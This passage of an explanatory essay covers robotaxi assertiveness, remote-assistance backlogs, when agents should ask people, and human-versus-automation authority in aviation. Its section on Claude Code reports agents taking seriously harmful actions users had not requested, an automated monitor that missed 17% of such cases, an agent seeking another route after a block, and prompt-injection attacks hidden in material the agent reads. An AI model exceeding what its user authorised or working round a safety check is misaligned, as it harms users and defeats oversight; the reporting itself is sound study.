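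Chris Ludwick, a senior director at Waymo, told Bindley that the company had been trying to make its cars "confidently assertive". He said Waymo could not otherwise have expanded in a city as busy as San Francisco, and that overly passive cars disrupt traffic. One passenger once sat in a Waymo for several minutes behind a double-parked car while people unloaded furniture, but she now thinks Waymos get around downtown at least as well as Uber drivers.

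Ludwick gave the example of a delivery truck blocking the lane. Drivers should not cross a double yellow line, but they should not obstruct traffic either, and most people would drive around the truck. Waymos now do the same, which solves the problem, though the safety exception California approved a few months later may not cover crossing the line for this reason.

Waymo also argues that an assertive driver does what other people expect, as one of its managers, David Margines, said in June 2025 (SFist, 2025). This is a good reason for a car to take its turn at a four-way stop, but not to change lanes without signalling, which makes it harder to predict. Waymo says it designs its cars to respect the rules of the road, so some of what people saw may have been mistakes unrelated to the new style.

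Critics think Waymo is risking its main selling point, safety, by making its robotaxis drive more aggressively. Wilkins, in *Waymo Has Been Reprogramming Its Robotaxis to Drive More Aggressively*, called the change bizarre for a company with such a good safety record. Pixel Envy's *Waymo Data Indicates Dramatic Safety Improvements Over Human Drivers* accused Waymo of treating that record as room to experiment. If they are right, the record should have got worse since the change.

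### What the crash figures show

Waymo publishes a running comparison of its crashes with those of human drivers. By the end of June 2026, its cars had driven 271.3 million miles with nobody at the wheel in five metropolitan areas. The table shows how many of their crashes injured someone, whoever was at fault, and how many such crashes Waymo would expect from average human drivers over the same distance in the same places.

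| Type of crash | Expected from humans | Waymo | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vehicles meeting at an intersection | 404 | 15 | −96% |
| One vehicle running into the back of another | 169 | 88 | −48% |
| Pedestrian | 93 | 7 | −93% |
| Sideswipe or similar | 68 | 12 | −82% |
| Cyclist | 65 | 9 | −86% |

Across all types, Waymo had 82% fewer injury crashes than the human benchmark. The running total mixes old software with new, so it could hide a recent decline. Subtracting Waymo's totals to December 2025 from the latest ones gives separate figures for the first half of 2026, when the assertive style was well established. Leaving out Atlanta, which Waymo added to the comparison in between, the rates per million miles are:

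| | To December 2025 | January to June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Miles driven | 170.7 million | 92.0 million |
| Injury crashes | 0.71 | 0.59 |
| Injury crashes, San Francisco Bay Area | 0.77 | 0.48 |
| Crashes in which an airbag went off | 0.28 | 0.33 |

Injury crashes became less frequent and airbag crashes became slightly more frequent, but both changes are small enough that they could be due to chance. Safety did not worsen at intersections, where cars negotiate most. Over the newly added miles, including Atlanta's, Waymo's cars had 5 injury crashes at intersections, compared with about 142 that Waymo would expect from human drivers, and 2 involving pedestrians, compared with an expected 27. If the assertive style had made the cars much more dangerous, these figures would probably show it.

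These figures cannot show that the change of style made the cars safer, because other things changed too. Waymo kept improving its software. It also seems to have moved into areas with safer roads, since the human benchmark for the Bay Area was lower in the later set of figures. The change of style also has no clear starting date. SFist described more humanlike driving in June 2025, but Fortune (2015) reported that Google was already designing its cars to drive more like people. The first column of the table therefore includes some assertive driving.

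The count also leaves out some of the harm that pushy driving could do. To match police records, Waymo includes a crash only if something touched the Waymo. If a Waymo cut in and the driver behind swerved into a third vehicle, that crash would not count. The count would also miss a pedestrian who jumped back onto the kerb. The comparison excludes freeways.

The human benchmark is also uncertain. Waymo starts from crashes reported to police, raises the injury figure because about a third of injury crashes go unreported, and gives more weight to the parts of each city where its cars drive most. Its benchmark for San Francisco is 6.71 injury crashes per million miles. In *Rise of the machines*, an Insurance Institute for Highway Safety study, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) used police reports from the wider urban area without those adjustments and got 1.27.

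Teoh and colleagues still found that Waymo's crash rate was 68% below that of human drivers over about 50 million driverless miles. They read incident reports from 2021 to 2024 and counted only crashes that a reasonable person would have reported to the police. Waymo's cars still drove cautiously for most or all of that period, so the study shows that a cautious fleet could be much safer than human drivers. It doesn't test whether a more assertive one would be safer still.

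### Hit from behind

One argument for assertiveness is that hesitant cars cause crashes because drivers behind expect them to go. The data seem at first to support this. Rear-end collisions make up nearly half of Waymo's injury crashes but only about a sixth of those in its human benchmark. Wiacek (2026), in *Characterization of ADS Performance by Pre-Crash Movement and Crash Type*, analysed reports on automated vehicles from all companies up to June 2025 and found that the other vehicle ran into the automated one in 97% of rear-end crashes. Automated cars without a safety driver were standing still in 78% of the cases where another vehicle hit them from behind.

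These percentages are misleading on their own. If a car almost never causes a crash, other people will cause most of the crashes it is in, even if those happen no more often than usual. The rate per mile is a better measure. Teoh and colleagues found that other drivers rear-ended Waymos 0.26 times per million miles, compared with 0.43 for human-driven cars. That is 40% lower, with a margin of error from 65% lower to 3% higher. Waymos rear-ended other cars 91% less often than human drivers did.

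So the polite Waymos were probably not hit from behind more often than human drivers are, but they may have been hit more often than necessary. In one crash reported to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, a Waymo was slowing behind a car at a red light when the light turned green. The car ahead drove off, but the Waymo stopped before the junction anyway, and the driver behind hit it. In another, a Waymo had stopped for a pedestrian on a marked crosswalk when a car hit it from behind. A more assertive car would have avoided the first collision, but it should still have stopped for the pedestrian. Crash statistics put both cases in the same category.

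The newer figures don't show whether assertiveness helped. Rear-end injury crashes were 44% below the human benchmark up to December 2025 and about 54% below it in the miles added since. But rear-end crashes serious enough to set off an airbag were 41% below the benchmark in both periods.

Most hesitation delays traffic without causing a crash, as when Waymos stopped in the road during the San Francisco blackout of December 2025. Andrew Hawkins, a transport journalist at The Verge, notes that blocked roads and delayed emergency crews rarely appear in crash data. Waymo's published figures therefore don't measure the main benefit it claims for its new style, which is less disruption to traffic.

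### School buses

Drivers throughout the United States must stop for a school bus with its red lights flashing and its stop arm out. Drivers have nothing to negotiate, and children may be crossing. In September 2025, Waymos began stopping for school buses and then driving on too soon. NHTSA, the federal regulator, opened an investigation the next month (*Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus*, 2025).

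NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) gives Waymo's explanation. The cars already had a feature to keep them out of the way of buses and other priority vehicles. Software released in August changed how the cars predicted what other road users meant to do. After that, a car waiting for a school bus could wrongly calculate that it was blocking the bus and drive past to get out of its way.

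According to Waymo, this behavior came from a rule about giving way, though it looked like extreme impatience. The car was supposed both to wait for the bus and to keep out of its way, and it followed the wrong duty. Waymo responded by ranking the two, so that avoiding obstruction no longer takes priority over waiting for a stopped school bus. Defenders of fixed rules recommend this kind of ranking. The case also shows how a rule that has worked for years can fail when engineers change the predictions that feed into it.

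Waymo linked 12 police citations to the fault but no collisions. It updated all 3,067 affected vehicles between 5 and 17 November and filed a formal recall in December. Transport Topics' *3,000 Waymo Taxis Recalled After School Bus Passing Problems* reported that the school district in Austin, Texas, had counted 19 incidents by then. Five came after Waymo assured the district in a letter of 5 November that updates were in place. Some of the cars in those five incidents may not yet have received the update, but Education Week (2026) reported that violations continued after the recall.

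One of the later cases had a different cause. On 12 January 2026, an empty Waymo in Austin was the first vehicle to stop for a bus that was picking up children. According to NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary account by the federal accident investigators, the car asked a remote worker in Michigan whether this was a school bus with active signals. The worker answered "No", and the car drove past. Five human drivers also passed the bus. The car was right to stop at first, and a more timid or more assertive driving style would not have changed the worker's answer.

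The district asked Waymo to keep its cars off the road while school buses were running, and Waymo refused. In *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*, Koopman, an automated vehicle safety specialist, points out that the company could also have put safety drivers in the cars or used bus-tracking apps to avoid the buses. He argues that after two failed fixes, people outside the company should have some say in when it suspends service. His argument seems reasonable, since a robotaxi company gains from keeping its cars running while children bear the risk.

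### Emergencies and police orders

Waymos have driven into emergency scenes they should have avoided and stayed put when they should have moved. Wilkins reports that one drove past a red light and into a police standoff in late 2025. Hawkins reports that another blocked an ambulance for about two minutes at the scene of a shooting in Austin in March 2026.

The clearest case of a car treating an order as an ordinary obstacle came on 6 November 2026. The California Highway Patrol was using patrol cars to slow and stop traffic on Interstate 280, near San Francisco, while a crew cleared debris. Potter describes in *A Waymo Robotaxi Tried To Pass Police Cars. It Didn't Go Well* how a Waymo came up to the stopped traffic and tried to get round it. The Waymo edged towards an opening near the patrol cars and paused. The officers closed the gap, and the Waymo went back into line.

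This sort of probing would have been fairly sensible among ordinary drivers. But the officers were not competing for space, and a driver who recognised a police blockade would not have tested it. The older, more passive software might have stayed in line, but it would also have stayed behind a delivery truck. The car needed a way to distinguish a police blockade from ordinary traffic.

On 17 November, California's Department of Motor Vehicles ordered Waymo to stop driving on the state's freeways. *Waymos Get Kicked Off California Freeways Again After Viral Incident on I-280* (Barmann, 2026) attributes the order to the police blockade. Waymo instead cited its cars' recent encounters with construction zones on Highway 101, according to KTVU's *Waymo ordered to stop driving on California freeways due to 'imminent hazard'* (2026). In ABC7's *California passenger stuck inside self-driving Waymo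 car through construction zone* (2026), a passenger said that in May his car had gone through a line of cones on the same highway and sped up, with police following. None of these freeway incidents would affect Waymo's crash comparison, even if someone had been hurt.

### Other companies and selectable styles

Most companies publish little or nothing about how far their cars drive, so it is hard to say whether other fleets are bolder or more timid. Teoh and colleagues could compare only the kinds of crash Waymo had with those of Cruise, a General Motors company that stopped running driverless cars in October 2023. Cruise's car was or may have been the main contributor in 9 of 41 driverless crashes serious enough to report to police, compared with 10 of 64 for Waymo. Cruise also had a larger share of crashes in which one car hit the side of another (29% against 17%) and a smaller share of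 rear-end crashes. That could mean Cruise's cars took more chances at junctions, but the numbers are small, and the two companies mostly drove in different places and years.

Tesla lets the driver choose how assertively the car drives. In late 2025, its driver-assistance system, which a human must supervise, offered profiles from "Sloth" to "Mad Max", which drives faster and changes lanes more often. Unlike the dial on the robot arm, this setting affects other people, because a driver who picks Mad Max saves time while other road users bear part of the risk. A fair system might let the driver choose how gently the car accelerates, but not how it treats people who have right-of-way.

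Crash rates for each profile would be hard to interpret, because people who choose Mad Max probably differ from other drivers in how closely they supervise the car and where they drive.

### Modelling a careful driver

The average human driver is a low standard, since the average includes people who are drunk or looking at their phones. In June 2026, Waymo introduced ReD, a virtual human driver to use as a reference. Dent (2026) reports in *Waymo made a virtual human driver to improve its robotaxis* that the company likened it to a crash dummy for behaviour. A crash dummy stands in for a human body so that engineers can repeat the same collision with different cars. ReD stands in for a person's decisions, so engineers can put it and the robotaxi into the same simulated situation and compare what they do.

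In January 2026, a Waymo car hit a child near a school in Santa Monica, California. The child had minor injuries, and NHTSA (2026) is investigating the collision. Waymo defended the car using its existing model of a driver who is sober and looking at the danger. It said that the car had braked to under 6 miles an hour, and that an attentive human would have hit the child at about 14. Education Week also reported this comparison.

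A careful driver pays attention and also slows down where a hazard is likely. Suppose a car is travelling at 8 metres per second, or 18 miles an hour, when a child runs out 9 metres ahead. An attentive driver who reacts in three-quarters of a second covers 6 metres before braking. Braking at 8 m/s², the car needs 4 metres to stop but has only 3, so it hits the child at 4 metres per second. A driver who had slowed to 6 metres per second because of a nearby school would have stopped with more than 2 metres to spare. If the reference driver starts at the robotaxi's speed, the comparison can't show that the robotaxi was going too fast.

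A model of careful and competent driving must therefore include what people do before any danger appears. It needs a speed for passing a school at drop-off time, a minimum gap for joining traffic, and a waiting time at a four-way stop. Taking these values from real drivers would also copy bad habits, such as rolling through stop signs, while taking them from the letter of the law would leave the car stuck behind the delivery truck. As with the values in Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, somebody has to decide how much risk is reasonable, and the company that sells the rides should not decide alone.

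### Measuring the difference

Crashes are too rare to show quickly whether a new driving style is harmful. Waymo had 7 pedestrian injury crashes in 271 million miles. If a bolder style doubled that rate, the company would need roughly 950 million miles with each style to have an 80% chance of detecting the change. At its pace in early 2026, the whole fleet would need nearly five years to drive that far in each style.

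Smaller events would give an answer much sooner. Waymo's sensors could record how hard other drivers have to brake for its cars, how close the cars come to pedestrians, and how often pedestrians stop or step back. The sensors also capture human drivers at the same junctions, and that data would be a better benchmark than citywide police reports. The company could isolate the effect of the driving style by randomly assigning it to half the cars in a city, with the rest of the software identical and a safety limit on both groups.

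The measurements should also separate encounters by who had right-of-way. Where a robotaxi clearly has to yield, as at a stopped school bus or police blockade, the published figure should be the number of failures per thousand such encounters. These failures should not be averaged with merges, because thousands of well-judged merges could obscure them.

In the remaining encounters, the test is how the robotaxi's choice affects everyone's time. When a Waymo promptly takes its turn at a four-way stop, it might save three seconds for its passenger and three for each driver waiting behind, and nobody has to brake. If it goes out of turn, its passenger still gains three seconds, but the driver whose turn it was loses three and may have to brake hard. A company that measured only its own journey times would count both as improvements.

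## When asking a person is better than acting

A machine that stops to ask yields the decision, but it also gives somebody work to do. A car that waits for a pedestrian needs nothing more from anyone, while a car that makes a confirmation request has to stand still until a remote worker approves or chooses its next action. It makes sense to treat asking as a third choice beside yielding and leading, because it takes up a person's time and causes a delay. The basic off-switch game left out these drawbacks because it assumed the person was always there and answered at once.

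### Two thresholds

In *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (1999), Horvitz, a researcher at Microsoft, worked out when a program should do nothing, ask or act. His example was LookOut, a program that read a user's email and offered to put meetings in the calendar. From the words of a message, LookOut estimated the probability, p, that the user wanted this. It could then compare the average value of each choice:

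value = p × (value if the user wants help) + (1 − p) × (value if not).

Horvitz scores every outcome from 0 to 1. Suppose the scores are as follows.

| | User wants an appointment | User does not |
|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 0.2 | 1.0 |
| Ask | 0.8 | 0.7 |
| Create the appointment | 1.0 | 0 |

Doing nothing is worth 1 − 0.8p, asking is worth 0.7 + 0.1p, and acting is worth p. The program should therefore do nothing when p is below 33%, act when it is above 78%, and ask in between.

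These thresholds depend on the user's situation. Someone in a hurry loses more if the program fails to help. If that lowers the score for wrongly doing nothing from 0.2 to 0, the program should start asking at 27%. Someone concentrating on other work loses more from a needless question. If that lowers the score for a needless question from 0.7 to 0.4, asking is best only between 50% and 67%. If that score is below 0.25, asking is never best, and the program should either act or do nothing.

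LookOut also tried to avoid bad guesses and badly timed questions. If it couldn't tell which day a message meant, it opened the calendar at the likeliest week and left the rest to the user. It waited longer before offering help with long messages, so that people had time to read them. If the user didn't answer its question, it apologised and disappeared after a time that depended on p.

Giving up was harmless because the user still had the email open and could make the appointment by hand. Horvitz's rule also gives each question a fixed value, no matter how long the answer takes. That is reasonable for a program with one user in front of it, but not for hundreds of cars that share a small group of remote staff.

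### The San Francisco blackout

On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electricity substation cut power to about a third of San Francisco, and traffic lights went dark. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* explains that its cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop and crossed more than 7,000 of them that day. But the cars sometimes requested confirmation from remote staff before crossing. The staff give advice and do not take control, according to Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025). So many requests came in at once that a backlog built up, and some cars stood at intersections waiting for a reply.

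Waymo counted 1,593 stops by its cars in the affected area, each lasting two minutes or more according to KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026). Waymo told The Voice of San Francisco that just over 800 cars had entered the area, so some must have stopped more than once. According to the county transportation authority, Waymos delayed an ambulance by 40 minutes and blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, including the one at the substation. Waymo said the surge of requests had also slowed its hotline for emergency services, where one 911 dispatcher spent 53 minutes on hold.

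Suppose, as an invented example, that 800 cars each ask a question after every 20 minutes of driving, which makes 40 requests a minute when all of them are moving. If 20 staff take 45 seconds over each request, they can answer only about 27 a minute, so a backlog grows. Waiting cars send no new requests, so the backlog would level off at about 270 cars, a third of the fleet, each standing in the road for about 10 minutes.

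With 400 cars instead of 800, the same staff would receive only 20 requests a minute and could handle 27, so most cars would get an answer almost immediately. This fits Waymo's statement that its confirmation checks had worked in smaller outages. A policy can work well for years and then fail when requests come in faster than the staff can handle them.

For a single car, the extra safety of a second opinion may well be worth a brief pause. But a car that considers only its own delay will ask too often, because each question also delays the ones queued behind it. The 20 staff in the example clear one question every 2.25 seconds, so a question with 400 others behind it adds 15 minutes to the combined wait of those 400.

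Handling requests for help in the order they arrive can make things worse. Smith, a legal scholar, notes in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams* that some robotaxis were blocking others, so staff might have needed to free particular cars first. He suspects that the industry has poor systems for prioritizing requests when there are too many. He also says that if a car waiting for help simply pauses in a traffic lane where a human driver would not, it should arguably count as level 3 automation, which relies on a human to take over, rather than level 4, which does not.

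Koopman told Fortune (2025) that the blackout looked like an "operational management failure", not a software failure in the cars. Waymo's remedy suggests that software was also part of the problem. Waymo said it had added the confirmation checks out of caution when it had fewer cars. After the blackout, it began sending the whole fleet a software update that gives cars information about regional power cuts, so that they can cross dark junctions more decisively. In Horvitz's terms, this information reduces a car's uncertainty about what to do, which moves it from asking to acting.

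Waymo also told the city that it had improved its staffing for major incidents, but would not give numbers. KQED reports that Waymo had 70 remote operators for about 3,000 cars nationwide. More staff would help, but a company is unlikely to pay all year for as many operators as it needs on its worst day.

The software update deals with power cuts, but an earthquake or a flood might leave every car needing help with a different problem at the same time. A more general fix would raise the threshold for asking as the queue of requests grows. When replies are slow, a car that can safely treat the junction as a four-way stop should do so, and one that can't should pull over before requesting help. California's rule that staff must answer within 30 seconds applies to calls from emergency officials, not requests from cars.

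### How often to check a long task

Software agents can have the opposite problem and ask too little. Many agents that carry out long tasks on a computer show the user their work only at the end, when an early mistake may already have spoiled everything after it. Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2026), in *When Should Users Check?*, watched eight people use such agents, and seven disliked seeing the work only at the end. When the result was wrong, they usually looked through the steps from the beginning until they found the mistake, told the agent how to fix it, and waited while it redid the rest.

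An agent that gets each step right 90% of the time completes ten steps without a mistake only 35% of the time. If each step takes 20 seconds and the agent goes wrong at step 2, a user who checks after step 5 has to wait 80 seconds for four steps to be redone. A user who checks only at the end has to wait 180 seconds for nine. But if the agent goes wrong at step 9, the check after step 5 takes time and saves very little.

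Zhou and colleagues' program weighs these possibilities for every place it could put a check. The probability that the first mistake comes at step m is

p₁ × p₂ × … × pₘ₋₁ × (1 − pₘ),

where p₁ is the chance of getting step 1 right, and so on. For each possible first mistake, the program adds up the time to check the work, find the mistake and redo the steps. It works backwards from the end of the task, as in Sequential Chicken, to find the set of checks with the lowest expected total.

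The researchers tested these schedules on 48 people, who supervised simulated agents that shopped online, edited images or played a cooking game. With the scheduled checks, people took 229 seconds per task on average, 13.5% less than the 265 seconds they took when they checked only at the end. The scheduled checks reduced the time by about 29% when the agent made its mistake early, but added 4.5% when it made the mistake late. Even so, 81% of participants preferred having the scheduled checks.

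The benefit would probably be smaller with a better agent. Six of each person's seven trials contained a mistake, and the schedules assumed that the agents got between 87.5% and 93% of steps right. At 99%, an agent would complete ten steps without a mistake 90% of the time, and most checks would find nothing. The model counts only time, but a check just before an agent pays for a flight may be worthwhile even if the agent is nearly always right.

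### One person and several agents

Such schedules assume that the user is available when the agent needs to check in. An engineer quoted in Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* usually has three or four coding sessions running at once and looks in on them when needed. If two sessions stop to ask questions at the same time, one has to wait.

In Wang and colleagues' October 2026 model, an agent that lacks a piece of information can ask for it or search old records, and every failed search makes it less likely that the records contain the answer. If the agent has nothing else to do, it needs two thresholds for the number of failed searches, one for when to ask and one for when to stop searching while it waits for a reply. It needs the second because it might still find the answer before the reply comes and withdraw the question.

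Suppose there is a 60% chance that the records contain the answer, and a search finds it half the time if it is there. The first search has a 30% chance of success, and the sixth, after five failures, about 2%. Let each period of delay cost 1, each search 0.1 and the person's time for answering 1. The person is free in half of all periods, so the average wait is two periods. While the agent waits, another search is worthwhile if

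q × (1 + 2) > 0.1,

where q is the chance that it succeeds. The agent should therefore keep searching until it has failed five times.

When the agent should ask depends on the penalty for interrupting the person. If the penalty is 1.5 or less, the agent should ask immediately and search while it waits. If the penalty is 8, the agent should ask after three failed searches, and if the penalty is 60, after six.

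An agent should sometimes ask sooner when it still has other work to do, because the person can answer while the agent works, whereas searching for the answer would take time away from that work. An agent that asks more questions is therefore not necessarily worse.

When several agents share one person, no formula that scores each question separately can always put the questions in the right order. In one of Wang and colleagues' examples, the records have a 75% chance of holding the answer to an urgent task and a 10% chance of holding the answer to a less urgent one. If these are the only two tasks, the person should answer the urgent question first. But if there is a third task whose answer only the person knows, the less urgent of the original two should go first, because the agent on the urgent task will probably find its own answer in the meantime, leaving the person free for the third.

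Wang and colleagues' method assigns a penalty to the delay that each pair of tasks causes by sharing the person. If two agents can only wait, the penalty is the less urgent task's cost of delay multiplied by the average wait for the person. In simulations with three or four tasks, this reduced total costs by 18% to 31% on average compared with common rules for when to ask. The simulations assume that the person always answers correctly and that the system knows how likely each search is to succeed. A real system would have to estimate those chances, but even a rough penalty would have discouraged some of the questions in the blackout.

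Another way to save attention is to decide in advance when one side should step in. Luo, Caetano and colleagues (2026), in *How Users Perceive Mixed-Initiative AI*, tried this with 66 people solving sliding-block puzzles. Participants started each puzzle with $3 and lost 1 cent a second, plus 5 cents for every move the AI made. A third had no help, a third pressed a button when they wanted help, and the rest set how many seconds they had to be idle before the AI stepped in.

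The button and timer groups performed about equally well, but the timer group had a better opinion of the AI. They also spent longer thinking before help arrived, an average of 7.3 seconds compared with 4.7. The AI always played the best moves, so the study can't show how people would feel about a timer that brought bad help. In this experiment the person got stuck, but a user could set a similar timer for how long an agent should search before asking.

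### Approving out of habit

Anthropic found that its coding agent, Claude Code, stopped for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest, and more often than users interrupted it. This roughly follows Horvitz's rule, since an agent is likely to be less sure about a hard task. But 32% of users' interruptions supplied missing technical context or corrections, so Claude probably failed to ask some questions it should have.

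Users give much less thought to permission prompts, in which the agent asks before running a command or changing a file. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users approve 97% of these prompts but reject 39% of the plans that Claude shows them before starting work. The high approval rate does not prove that users are careless, because most commands are harmless and a careful user would approve them too.

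An experiment by Anthropic is better evidence. Anthropic had 1,053 paid testers work with the coding agent and, partway through, replaced one prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it. They refused about 17% of the dangerous commands that came early in a session, but about 5% of those that came after 50 or more other prompts. An automated check blocked 89% of the same commands.

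The testers were not working on their own projects and had little to lose, so they may have been less careful than people are with their own files. Anthropic also looked at real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Among those with manual approval, 6.3% contained a seriously harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those with the automated check. Users chose which mode to work in, so they may have given the agent different kinds of task in each.

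In August 2026, Anthropic made automated checking of Claude Code's actions the default for most individual and team subscribers. Many users had already stopped approving actions one by one, and a quarter of interactive sessions started with approval prompts switched off. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains that the agent can read files and edit those in its own project freely, while a separate model checks riskier actions, such as running most commands. If that model blocks an action, the agent looks for another way. After three blocks in a row or 20 in a session, the agent stops and asks the user.

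This check also makes mistakes. In an earlier test on 52 real cases where Claude had gone beyond what the user wanted, the check missed 17%. In those misses, it usually detected the danger but wrongly treated the action as one the user had agreed to. The programmer Simon Willison (2026), in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, accepts that constant prompts do not keep people safe, but points out that the check let through 11% of the dangerous commands in the newer experiment. Trajectory Labs, an outside firm that Anthropic commissioned, also tried 720 attacks that hid malicious instructions in material the agent reads, and none succeeded with the check on. Willison wants more independent confirmation of that result. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems.

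### Is asking the safe default?

An AI agent can do harm while it waits for an answer, although designers often treat asking as the safe choice. A coding agent usually loses only time, perhaps a night if its user has gone to bed, but driverless cars have blocked fire engines while waiting. In some emergencies there is no time to ask at all. A designer who relies on questions therefore has to decide what the agent will do if nobody answers.

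Asking a person can also make things worse. The Waymo in Austin that asked about a school bus had already stopped correctly, but it drove past the bus because a remote worker gave the wrong answer. As with the X-rays in learning to defer, handing over a decision improves accuracy only if the person is more likely to be right than the machine.

Supporters of asking can reply that habitual approval is a reason to ask fewer questions, not to stop asking. Suppose an agent makes 1,000 approval requests, one of them dangerous, and the user spends 5 seconds on each, or about 83 minutes in total. If an automated check sent the user only the 20 riskiest, the user could spend about 4 minutes on each in the same time.

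Fewer prompts would probably help, but the experiment suggests they are not enough. Even early in a session, testers approved about 83% of the dangerous commands, so fatigue can explain only part of the problem. Some testers may not have understood what the commands would do. Users reject far more plans than commands, perhaps because they know what they want done but not what each command does. A user can answer a question such as "Should I delete all customer records from before 2020?" from what they already know, but may not be able to judge a line of code that way.

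Some decisions belong to the user, even if the agent would nearly always guess correctly. A company may want a person to approve every payment because that person is responsible for the money. This is a good reason to ask, but asking works only if the person reads the request. A careless approval can also do harm later, because the automated check sometimes treated permission for one action as permission for a similar one.

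An agent has the most reason to ask a person before taking an action that nobody can undo, and such actions seem to be rare. In a sample of nearly a million actions by agents built on Anthropic's models, Claude classified only 0.8% as irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. If that estimate is roughly right, an agent could ask before every irreversible action and still take more than 99% of its actions without interrupting its user.

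## Who should prevail when person and machine disagree in an emergency

In ordinary operation, a program can often blend its command with the person's. In an emergency this may be useless, since averaging a command to climb with a command to descend would keep an aircraft on its collision course. One side then has to prevail. One common answer is that the person must always be able to override the machine, because its sensors may be faulty or its designers may not have foreseen the situation. Another is that the machine should act when the person is too slow, mistaken or unconscious. Aviation has decades of experience with both approaches, and its accident investigators publish detailed reports on what went wrong.

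### The collision over Überlingen

On the night of 1 July 2002, a Russian Tupolev airliner and a Boeing 757 cargo plane were heading for the same point at 36,000 feet over southern Germany. Both carried TCAS, a system that detects nearby aircraft and issues a command to climb or descend if a collision looks likely. The systems on two aircraft coordinate, so that one crew gets the command to climb and the other the command to descend. The pilots had to carry out the commands themselves, and were expected to start within five seconds.

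*Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004), from the German accident investigation bureau BFU, reconstructs the last minute before the collision. One controller in Zurich was handling all the traffic in his area from two workstations. Technicians had switched off his main telephones and part of his conflict-warning system for maintenance, and he noticed the danger late. He began telling the Tupolev's crew to descend 43 seconds before the collision. Seven seconds later, as the Tupolev started down, TCAS issued a command to climb to its crew and a command to descend to the Boeing's crew.

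A co-pilot with no official duty on the Tupolev's flight pointed out the TCAS command to climb. The captain replied that the controller was guiding them down. The controller then repeated his instruction to descend and wrongly told them that the other aircraft was on their right. The Boeing's crew obeyed TCAS and reported their descent 13 seconds before the collision, but the controller missed the message because another aircraft was calling him. All 71 people on the two aircraft died.

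The controller's instruction was late, but the BFU thinks it would still have prevented the collision if TCAS had not reacted. The aircraft would also have missed each other if both crews had obeyed TCAS. They collided because one crew followed the controller and the other followed TCAS.

TCAS had more recent information than the controller, whose screen could not have shown the Boeing's descent until 16 seconds after TCAS commanded it. The BFU accepts in principle that pilots should have the final decision, but argues that they have no better basis for it than TCAS can give them.

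The rules in 2002 were contradictory. The Tupolev's manual prohibited manoeuvres against a TCAS command, but also described air traffic control as the basic system for avoiding collisions. ICAO, the UN's aviation agency, had said in its 1997 training objectives that pilots should follow TCAS when it conflicted with a controller, and it reminded governments of this after the accident (ICAO, 2002). But its operating procedures left pilots "full authority" to choose. Conflicting instructions from TCAS and a controller had already caused a near-collision over Japan in January 2001, according to ICAO's *Airborne Collision Avoidance System II (ACAS II)* (2003).

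Under the amended procedure in ICAO (2003), pilots must follow a TCAS command immediately, even if it conflicts with a controller's instruction, and must never manoeuvre opposite to it. They may refuse only if following the command would endanger the aircraft, and stall, wind shear and ground proximity warnings take precedence. Seeing another aircraft is a poor reason to refuse, because it may not be the one TCAS has detected. British law contains the same rule in the UK Civil Aviation Authority's *SERA.11014 ACAS resolution advisory (RA)*.

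### How often pilots obey

Giving TCAS priority has not made pilots follow it reliably. In *The Assessment of Pilot Compliance with TCAS RAs*, Michalski and Drozdowski (2022) used a year of European radar data to check 1,176 commands. Their summary, *What's Going On Up There?*, reports that pilots followed only 38%. *TCAS Needs Your Help!*, a reminder from the air traffic controllers' federation IFATCA, reports that 34% of the responses went in the opposite direction.

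The 38% figure is probably too harsh. The stricter of the study's two methods checks whether an aircraft has reached the required vertical speed after as little as 8 seconds. A pilot in level flight who takes the permitted 5 seconds to react and then accelerates at the standard rate needs another 3.1 seconds to reach a descent of 1,500 feet per minute, and so would narrowly fail.

The second method allows for this. Airbus' *Safe Handling of TCAS Alerts* reports that, by this method, 58.7% of responses were correct and crews changed course too little in another 29.8%. In the remaining 11.5%, crews did nothing, overreacted or went the wrong way. For commands to climb or descend, which demand the largest changes, only 33.7% of responses were correct.

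Michalski and Drozdowski did not study why pilots failed to comply, but Airbus has some evidence that pilots don't mind the machine acting. On many Airbus aircraft, the autopilot can fly the TCAS manoeuvre while the crew watches, ready to take over at any time. In an analysis of more than 130,000 flights by two Airbus models, crews left the autopilot on for 91% of these manoeuvres. Some of the poor responses may therefore come from the difficulty of flying a sudden manoeuvre by hand.

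In the first real emergency use of Garmin's automatic landing system, two pilots let it land the aircraft near Denver, according to AIN's *Emergency Autoland Reshapes Light Aircraft Market* (2026). The system took over when the cabin lost pressure. Both pilots had put on oxygen masks and remained conscious, but they left the system in control because they were in cloud and ice over mountains.

### The Boeing 737 MAX

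The 737 MAX accidents are the strongest evidence for the other side. Boeing had added a program called MCAS, which could push the nose down without a command from the pilots when the angle between the wing and the oncoming air seemed steep enough to risk a stall. The original version relied on one sensor at a time, although the aircraft had two.

On 29 October 2018, a Lion Air 737 MAX crashed into the sea near Jakarta, killing all 189 people on board. The *Aircraft Accident Investigation Report* (2019) by KNKT, Indonesia's transport safety committee, found that a sensor measuring the angle between the wing and the oncoming air was reading about 21 degrees too high. MCAS, an automated flight control function that relied on that sensor, pushed the nose down. The captain used switches on the control wheel to bring it back up, but about five seconds after he released them, MCAS started again.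 This happened more than 20 times before the crash.

An Ethiopian Airlines 737 MAX crashed in March 2019, killing 157 people. Ethiopia's investigators, quoted in AeroInside's *Ethiopian B38M near Bishoftu on Mar 10th 2019, impacted terrain after departure*, blamed repeated nose-down inputs from MCAS after a false sensor reading. The NTSB accepts that MCAS made these inputs, but thinks something, probably a bird, had broken off part of the sensor.

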